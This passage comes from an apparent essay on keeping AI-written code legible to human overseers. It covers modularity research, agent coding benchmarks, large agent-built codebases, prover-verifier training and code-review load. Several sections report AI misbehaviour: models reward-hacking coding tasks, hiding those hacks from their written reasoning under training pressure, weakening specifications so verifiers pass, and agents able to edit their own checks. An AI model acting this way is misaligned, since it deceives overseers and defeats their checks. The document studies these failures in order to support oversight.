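A lineage record is also only as reliable as the code that writes it, and an agent that can edit all of its own code might edit that code too. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system one part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest. The code that writes the lineage record would belong in that part.

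## Codebases written by AI agents, and the use of module boundaries

A person can read the six edits behind the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent in an afternoon. In early 2026, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic described much larger codebases written by AI agents, of about a million lines and 100,000 lines respectively. Nobody can keep that much code in mind, so overseers need good module boundaries to understand it.

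### Modules that hide decisions

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas asked how programmers should divide a program into modules. His example was a program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line (so "the old house" also gives "old house the" and "house the old"), sorts the results and prints them. The obvious division gives each step its own module, but all four modules then handle the stored text directly. If someone moves the text from memory to disk, every module has to change.

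Parnas proposed starting from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. In his version, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get, for example, the second letter of the third word in line 12. A module's interface consists of the requests it accepts and what it must return. With this design, moving the text to disk means rewriting only the storage module.

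This also helps readers. Someone who wants to understand the printing module needs to know what the storage module is required to do, but not how it does it. An overseer looking for faults also has to check that the storage module meets those requirements. Good boundaries still make the job manageable, because the overseer can check one requirement at a time.

### When modules arise without a designer

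Living things have modules that nobody designed, such as organs, and biologists have used simulated evolution to find out why. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks such as logic circuits towards goals that kept changing. For example, the goal might change from (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) to (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them.

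The networks became modular when the goals changed in this way, but not when the goal stayed fixed. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes push the population towards networks that are only a few mutations away from a good solution to each goal. For example, a circuit with a separate part for each XOR can switch goals by changing how it combines the parts' outputs. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later used a simpler mathematical model to explain why such changes can also speed up evolution (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

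Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks under a goal that never changed. The networks received an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained an "object", meaning one of certain patterns. In 50 trials, selection was based only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network got right. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second criterion applied only 25% of the time, so performance still mattered more. Each trial ran for 25,000 generations.

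Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score, Q. They calculated it by dividing a network into the most distinct groups they could find, then subtracting the share of connections expected to fall inside the groups by chance from the share that did. In a network with two equal groups, about 50% of connections would fall inside a group by chance. If 92% do, Q is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42.

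| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one node that solved the left half and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt when the goal changed from "both halves" to "either half" (median) | 65 | 3 |

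Selection for performance alone did not produce modules in these experiments. Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks and found some that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, including many with extensive, tangled wiring. These networks all get the same score when only performance is measured, as would a short program and a bloated one with the same output.

The 39% of networks in the fourth row are the most useful to a reader. Each has a node whose output means "there is an object on the left", so a person could check that half of the network separately. Most of the networks evolved with a connection cost had no such pair of nodes, even though they were more modular on average. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led to hierarchy, with modules arranged in levels, when the task had a hierarchical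 structure.

A connection cost differs from parsimony pressure because it penalises the links between parts instead of the parts themselves. A program search could similarly penalise every dependency between two files. The search might then put everything in one file, so it would also need a limit on file size.

These were tiny networks that started from random connections. Language models have learned from large amounts of code that people had divided into modules, so an agent may produce modules without that pressure.

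### What happens when agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repeatedly extending their own code, without prescribing its structure. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hides the choice of language behind an interface can mostly add new modules, while one that scatters rules about Python throughout its first version has to rework them repeatedly.

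At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and its own code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. This standard is strict because it includes the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of core functions at 66.8% of checkpoints.

The researchers also measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far complexity is concentrated in a few functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises by one with each branch:

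mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 15 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

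| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one case, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

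Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code. That figure is less reliable than the averages because it compares checkpoints, which each add a substantial feature, with changes sampled from a project's history. Erosion is also an imperfect measure of modularity. Splitting the 100-line function above into three pieces, each with a complexity of 5 or less, would reduce the program's erosion to zero, but if all three pieces relied on the same hidden assumption, a reader would still have to study them together.

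Simple instructions greatly improved the quality of the code. A prompt listing wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT-5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28, both below the average for the human projects. But with this prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. The code also started out better but generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT-5.4's, which improved over time with this prompt.

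Newer models write less repetitive code, but their code is not clearly better structured. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3%, on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. Its verbosity in that run was 0.16, below the human average, but its erosion was 0.56. Erosion for the other models released after GPT-5.5 ranges from 0.47 to 0.79.

Models can also create too many modules. In a blog post on two earlier models, Orlanski writes that Claude Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Readers have to compare near-duplicates for small differences, and when there are too many layers, they may have to open six files to find the one line that performs an operation.

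### Whether people find the code harder to change

None of these measurements involved a person trying to work with the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did, with more encouraging results. The experiment gave 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, a small Java web application for finding recipes.

In the first phase, participants added a search by time, about half of them with AI assistants. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a search by cost without AI help. The median time was 136 minutes for those who started from AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for those who started from the other code, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Code quality, scored automatically from 1 to 10, was almost the same for the two groups, at 8.49 and 8.44 respectively.

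The experiment is evidence against a large penalty for people who inherit AI-assisted code, but it cannot exclude a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and the experiment had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. One possible warning sign is that 55% of people who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of the others. But they also removed such problems more often (20% against 9%).

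The results of the two studies are compatible. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly from people who used AI for code completion and chat. A developer was in charge of every change, and each solution was handed to another developer once. In SlopCodeBench, agents made up to eight successive changes without anyone in charge. A follow-up experiment could give developers an agent's code from the first and last checkpoints of a problem and time them as they add the same feature to each.

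### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

An engineering team at OpenAI enforced module boundaries instead of relying on its coding agent to create them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product under the rule that people would write no code. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the tools for managing the code.

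The project began in late August 2025 with an empty repository. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. A team that grew from three engineers to seven had directed Codex in making roughly 1,500 accepted changes. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

A person reading one line per second would need about 35 eight-hour days to read a million lines once. The codebase grew by about 9,000 lines per working day, which would take two and a half hours to read at that speed. Three people could have shared the reading, but few people could understand unfamiliar code that quickly.

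The team divided each area of the product, such as its settings, into the same six layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction along this sequence. Functions that every area needs, such as logging in, enter through a single interface called Providers. Six layers could have 30 one-way dependencies between them. Fixing the direction allows at most 15, and the team permits only a limited set of those.

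Automated checks called linters enforce these rules. If Codex writes code that depends on a forbidden layer, the check fails, and the error message includes instructions for fixing the code. Other checks limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Within a layer, Codex has considerable freedom. For instance, the team requires it to check the format of incoming data at each boundary but does not specify how. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team working with agents needs it early.

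Even with these rules, the code deteriorated because Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote down its preferences as rules, such as using a shared helper instead of writing a new one, and had Codex regularly check for violations and propose corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in less than a minute, and the system then accepts them automatically.

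Lopopolo's account is good evidence that a small team can run a product this way for five months. It is weaker evidence that the layers were the reason it worked, because the team had no comparison project without them and published no measurements of code quality. Lopopolo also says the team does not yet know how well the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

### What readability for agents does for people

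Lopopolo's team made the repository readable for Codex first, but many of the resulting choices also help people. Each run of Codex starts without memories of earlier ones, so, much like a newly hired engineer, it needs a short overview, consistent names and written explanations. A single long instruction file failed because it went out of date and crowded out the task. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and a human overseer could start from the same file. A separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

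Other choices help agents more than people. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library inside the repository, such as a helper that limits how many tasks run at once, so that Codex could inspect and test the code. An experienced programmer may already know the public version but would have to read the new one. Repeated code is also a smaller problem for an agent that can search the whole repository in seconds than for someone reading file by file.

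Lopopolo accepts that the code does not always match people's stylistic preferences, provided that it is correct, maintainable and readable for future runs of the agent. This standard does not require that a person be able to follow the code. The team could test whether people can, with little effort, by choosing a feature at random every month and asking an engineer to explain it within an hour without help from Codex.

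The dependency checks may be the most valuable part of the system for an overseer. A person could read one check, perhaps a few hundred lines, and learn that no declared dependency in the million-line codebase runs in the wrong direction. But Codex also wrote the checks, and it often accepts its own changes. An overseer who relies on the checks should therefore prevent the agent from altering them without approval, for the same reason that a self-improving agent should not control its own lineage record.

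### The C compiler written by parallel agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run, for the programming language C. He reports that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

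Carlini gave the agents little guidance about the code itself and put most of his effort into the tests. Each agent chose a task, wrote a file to claim it, made its changes and combined them with the others' work. Some agents had special roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the overall design.

He did specify one important boundary. The compiler first translates C into an intermediate representation, an internal language not tied to any one processor, and then translates that into instructions for a particular processor. The code that generates ARM instructions therefore doesn't have to handle the details of C. Compiler engineers had settled on this division decades earlier, so the agents had a well-known structure to follow, whereas the OpenAI team had to devise more of its own.

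Boundaries also helped the agents find faults. When they first tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler, which works because the two compilers' outputs can be linked together. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. Halving the suspect files each time would isolate one bad file among 1,000 in ten rounds, without anyone reading the compiler.

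The tests did not keep the code easy to extend. Towards the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke functions that had worked before, even though Carlini added stricter automatic checks. He calls the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might write. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation. Both assessments are expert opinions, one from the person who ran the project, and neither man timed other engineers as they tried to change the compiler.

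The project is also an unusually favourable case. C has a detailed specification, large test suites already existed, and GCC could supply a correct answer for almost any input. Most software, including an agent's scaffold, has nothing comparable to check against.

### Lost reasons for design decisions

If each module hides a decision, someone who wants to change the module needs to know the reason for that decision. Suppose a module deletes user records after 35 days. The number might come from a law, a contract or an agent's guess, and only in the last case could an engineer safely change it to 20.

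*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about problems like this, held by the Computing Community Consortium, which organises research planning for US computer science. It warns that when AI generates a system, the reasons for both large and small design choices are "entirely lost". It predicts a "maintenance deficit", in which teams inherit software that they cannot safely repair or adapt. It recommends recording how a user's original request became a specification, how the specification changed, and why.

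This is the judgement of a group of experts, not a measurement, and "entirely" is too strong. OpenAI's team keeps plans for complex work in the repository, with logs of progress and decisions. Carlini's agents often kept notes on failed approaches. By contrast, Lopopolo gives the example of a design discussion between people on Slack, a chat service, that someone who joined three months later would not know about.

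SlopCodeBench gives some idea of what happens without records of past decisions, since agents start each checkpoint without the previous conversation. Some of the decay may happen because they no longer have the reasons for their earlier choices. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to write a plan before coding, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29, but the code still got worse over time. Those plans covered the current task, not past decisions. A better test would require agents to record their decisions at every checkpoint and compare their later code with that of agents that could not see the records.

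These records could be organised around Parnas's definition, with one short entry per module stating the decision it hides, the reason for it and the main alternative. If modules averaged 2,000 lines, a million-line codebase would need about 500 entries, which a person could read in a few days. Since an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, an overseer could check a sample of them against outside evidence, such as the law that supposedly requires deletion after 35 days.

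### Faults that arise between modules

Modules can each work as specified and still cause problems together. Suppose a module that sends requests to a server makes up to three attempts if the server doesn't respond. The module that calls it also makes up to three attempts, and so does the one above that. Each policy is sensible by itself. But when the server is overloaded, one user click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, which makes the overload worse. None of the interfaces includes the number of attempts, so someone who reads the modules one at a time could easily miss the problem.

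Carlini's agents encountered faults of this general kind. After they fixed the files that failed individually, some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked without the other. Such faults are much harder to find by testing, because 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini had to use delta debugging, a method that removes parts of a failing case until only the parts needed for the failure remain.

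Burns and colleagues expect similar problems when several agents build one system. Even if every agent completes its own task, they write, the combined system rarely preserves properties such as speed, numerical accuracy and safety. These properties belong to the whole system. Modules can also affect one another outside their interfaces, for example by changing the same database table or competing for memory. A linter that checks declared dependencies would detect neither. Timing can cause trouble too, as it did when Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects that its design file did not describe.

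Engineers can make some of these interactions explicit in the interfaces. For example, the module that sends requests could accept a limit on the total number of attempts, which every module above it would then have to pass on. Engineers can also test the whole system under stress, for instance by deliberately slowing the server and counting the requests. Both methods work best for interactions that somebody has anticipated.

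A language model inside a scaffold is a harder case because its interface specifies almost nothing about what the returned text will contain. The model accepts text and returns text, and a linter can verify that every call goes through the right layer. But if one module uses the model to summarise a log and another acts on the summary, a single omitted warning can change what the agent does next, even though the code on both sides of the boundary is correct.

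## Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Besides applying size penalties, layers and linters to code, developers could change the model that writes it by rewarding work that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the first direct experiment on this at OpenAI. Their model solved school maths problems and explained its steps, rather than writing code.

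The researchers count a solution as legible if people accept it when it is right and are not fooled by similar-looking solutions that are wrong. This definition is narrow, since it leaves out whether the reader could predict or modify anything, but it makes legibility easy to measure. Researchers can show someone a solution, start a clock and ask whether it is correct.

### A writer, a weaker checker and deliberate mistakes

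The method is a game between two language models, a writer that produces solutions and a checker that scores how likely each one is to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call them the prover and the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the checker had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train. It stands in for human readers, whose judgements would be too slow and expensive to collect throughout training.

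The writer has two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince the checker. Each round of training goes like this:

1. The researchers train the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original writer and the writers of earlier rounds. They know the right answer to every problem, so they can label each solution automatically.
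2. They train the writer against this checker by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random each time.
3. They add the new solutions to the checker's training data, reset both models to their original weights and start the next round.

The sneaky role prevents the checker from relying on superficial signs of quality. A trick that works in one round appears in the checker's training data in the next, so the writer has to find another. In one example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which most readers would notice. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then calculates 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

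The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1. Above the average, the reward is the difference from the average, with a minus sign if the solution does not suit the role. In this example the average score is 0.5:

| Solution | Checker's score | Difference from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
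|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row scores lower than the wrong but fairly convincing one in the second. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering deliberately. They also tried a rule that rewarded convincingness only when a solution suited its role, but training went less well. The two roles soon developed different styles, which a checker can learn to recognise without learning anything about correctness.

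The checker's size also mattered. Training behaved similarly with checkers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the writer's computing power. Training with a checker that had a ten-thousandth became unstable, and the writer produced rambling nonsense. A checker as large as the writer did not become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the writer could anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings for these extremes, so the limits are approximate.

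### How well people could judge the solutions

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the writer. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first tested a model trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer because it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as they did with less optimised ones, and they took longer. Legibility declined most on questions that the model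 could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

Over successive rounds of checkability training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as accurately as solutions from the original writer model, which had learned from human-written maths. The training used no human judgements, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

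The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at judging them in later rounds, as the researchers expected, but this was a pilot study with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

### The cost in correct answers

The helpful writer solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, it achieved about half of the possible improvement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful writer and 80% for the other. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. A developer who competes on benchmark scores would be reluctant to accept it.

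Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate was too pessimistic, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested training one model to find answers and a second to turn the first model's working into something people can check.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution and had to keep its answer. The translator played the game against a small checker, and a sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers.

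| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single writer trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They acknowledge that the comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because the single writer in that game had no space to work out an answer before explaining it.

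The translator also cannot correct the solver. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in those cases the translator has to present the wrong answer. An overseer would receive a tidy explanation whether or not the answer was right, and would still have to find any mistake. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, so its steps may have little to do with how the solver got there.

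More recent models may have a similar legibility problem. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave the first part of each to a much weaker model, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. Reasoning scores well if the weaker model often gets the right answer, even from an early part.

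Models that solved more problems tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. The pattern is loose, though, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Shorter reasoning was not necessarily more helpful. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh for helpfulness, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. A reward for brevity, like a penalty on program size, might remove steps that a reader needs. The study compared finished models, so it cannot show that training for correctness caused the pattern, and it had no human readers.

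### From school mathematics to research code

There are good reasons to expect something similar to work for code. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests, which resembles the correctness-only training that made the maths solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues use a sorting program to illustrate the danger of code that sacrifices clarity for speed. But they tested only maths and left code for future work.

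The largest obstacle is that training requires known answers. A school maths problem has one correct number, and a program can compare it with the writer's answer. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the data pipeline for a successor system. The new code should run faster, keep the useful documents, leave out private ones and avoid leaking test questions into the training data. Tests cover some of this, but someone would have to label the whole pipeline as right or wrong. If the tests missed a leak, training would reward the writer for a faulty pipeline and teach the checker to accept it.

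Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the writer only for the checker's score, without using the correct answers. The writer learned to exploit the checker instead of solving problems, and they ended each round once its accuracy had fallen below 20%. The checker became harder to fool over the rounds, since its training still used the correct answers, but in a small pilot, human accuracy did not improve significantly. For research code with open requirements, developers could easily end up with a reward that depends only on a checker's score.

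One way to get reliable labels would be to insert known faults into well-tested programs. This would cover faults inside a function better than faults between modules, which nobody would think to insert.

Length is another obstacle. A person can read a whole maths solution in 45 seconds, but a change to a codebase may depend on thousands of lines elsewhere. A checker that could ask questions might cope better. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several versions of the game. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues used, the writer sends one message and the checker decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this limits the kinds of problem the checker can verify, even in theory, and that the checker can verify many more with several rounds of questions and answers. They also construct a case in which a valid way of checking exists, but the players can settle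 on strategies that don't produce a valid check.

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments include a task in which a weaker model must decide whether code meets its description, with help from a stronger model it cannot trust. This is closer to an overseer's job than school maths is. But the aim is for the weaker model to decide correctly, and it can do so even when people can't read the code.

Other researchers have replaced the weaker model with a formal verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses one to train a model on specifications that the system itself proposes. A confident explanation cannot change the verifier's result, and any program the verifier accepts meets the specification. But the specification may not express what people wanted. For example, if it requires only that a sorting function return a list in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass.

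A model rewarded for passing verification has an incentive to find or create such gaps. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that the verifier can certify programs no engineer would accept, and that models asked to write both specifications and code sometimes weaken the specifications. Its training method therefore includes an audit that checks whether the specification is intact and overrides the verifier's result. An overseer would need to read the specification but not necessarily the code.

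### When the text changes but the behaviour does not

Training can make a model's text look better without improving the process that produced it. This matters most for chain of thought, because overseers rely on it to notice misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes an agent asked to repair a small code repository. Its written reasoning revealed reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that training chain of thought to be legible could encourage models to hide their intentions.

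Google later found evidence of something like this. To estimate the effect of training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, it analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
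| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted suspicious terms would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved, although judging by the solutions, it seemed to be getting worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks were still visible to someone who read the reasoning closely, but a growing minority were not.

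In a comparable run, the model mentioned hacks about as often after its reasoning was hidden from the scoring as it had before. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less, although the comparison covers only two runs.

Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody is trying to change it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack programming tasks. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still learned to hack, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. Perhaps the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the trained models from mentioning it. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty of the same kind, which is common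 in reinforcement learning.

The danger is smaller for code than for reasoning because a computer executes the code as written. If training makes a function clearer and it still works, the overseer benefits whatever the model's reasons were for writing it that way. Comments, names and explanations of design choices are more like chain of thought, since a model can improve them without changing what the program does. Developers could reward legible code while leaving the model's reasoning alone, and remove the comments before the checker scores the code so that a reassuring comment above a faulty line can't raise the score.

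## Code review when AI writes most of the code

In code review, a person or a model inspects a proposed code change before it is merged, or added to the shared codebase. Review is often the only chance for someone other than the author to stop a fault from entering a successor system. Even if training makes a model's code easier to check, somebody still has to check it, and the amount of code is growing fast.

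### How much code there is to review

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company's code in April.

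The 80% is probably an underestimate. Anthropic's method of attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining lines come from automatically generated files. The eightfold rise is a weaker measure of progress because it counts lines regardless of their value. Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has tried to estimate the size of this overstatement, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Kwa's rough central estimate is that Claude's code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code, which would make an eightfold rise in lines about a 4.4-fold rise in useful output. He doubts that wordiness accounts for much more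 than that, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times within two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

This correction matters less to reviewers because they have to read the wordy code too. Kwa also points out that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may have no time to read any code, and the code could become even wordier as a result.

Suppose an engineer spends five hours a week reviewing 15 changes of 100 lines each, and then output rises eightfold but the review hours stay the same.

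| | Before | Eight times as many changes | Same number of changes, each eight times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Lines per change | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Minutes per change | 20 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Lines per minute | 5 | 40 | 40 |

Either way, the engineer has 1.5 seconds per line. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 120 changes would take 40 hours, the whole working week. Engineers who used to spend more than an eighth of their time on review cannot keep reviewing at their old pace after an eightfold rise, even if they do nothing else.

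Assuming fixed review hours is pessimistic, since people who no longer type code have more time to review it. If the engineer reviewed for 20 hours a week instead of five, each change would get ten minutes, half as much as before.

Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose writing a change takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/8) = 3.3 times as fast. Even instant writing would make it only five times as fast. Going faster still would require spending less time on review, which a company with close competitors will be tempted to do.

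### What human reviewers find, and how fast they can read

In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft by interviewing and surveying developers and sorting hundreds of review comments. Developers and managers said the main reason for review was to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, usually a small logic error. Suggestions for improving the code were about twice as common. Review also kept people informed about what their colleagues were changing. Reviewers had the most difficulty understanding the change and the reason for it.

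A later Microsoft study, by Amiangshu Bosu, Michaela Greiler and Bird, covered 1.5 million review comments. Reviewers made useful comments more often if they had worked with the same files before, and less often if the change touched many files. Someone who approves agents' work across a large codebase sees more files and knows each of them less well, so both results suggest they will make fewer useful comments.

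Google originally introduced code review to make developers write code that other developers could understand. In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines, and most changes had a single reviewer. The median developer spent about 2.6 hours a week on review. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take about 21 hours a week, which is possible but would make review the largest part of the job.

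The best-known figures on reading speed come from a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software. It recommended reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, because reviewers who read faster or reviewed more at once found fewer defects per line. The engineer with 40 lines per minute would be reading 2,400 lines an hour, about five times the recommended limit. The study did not assign reading speeds at random, so some people may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects. The exact thresholds are therefore doubtful, but someone reading at 2,400 lines an hour almost certainly misses things.

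Agents could at least keep each change small. Eight 100-line changes are easier to review than one 800-line change if each of the eight makes sense by itself.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

One way to save reviewers' time is to rely on tests. METR (2026) examined whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass tests, using SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of the SWE-bench problems. Four maintainers of three of the open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. All the changes in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests.

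The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

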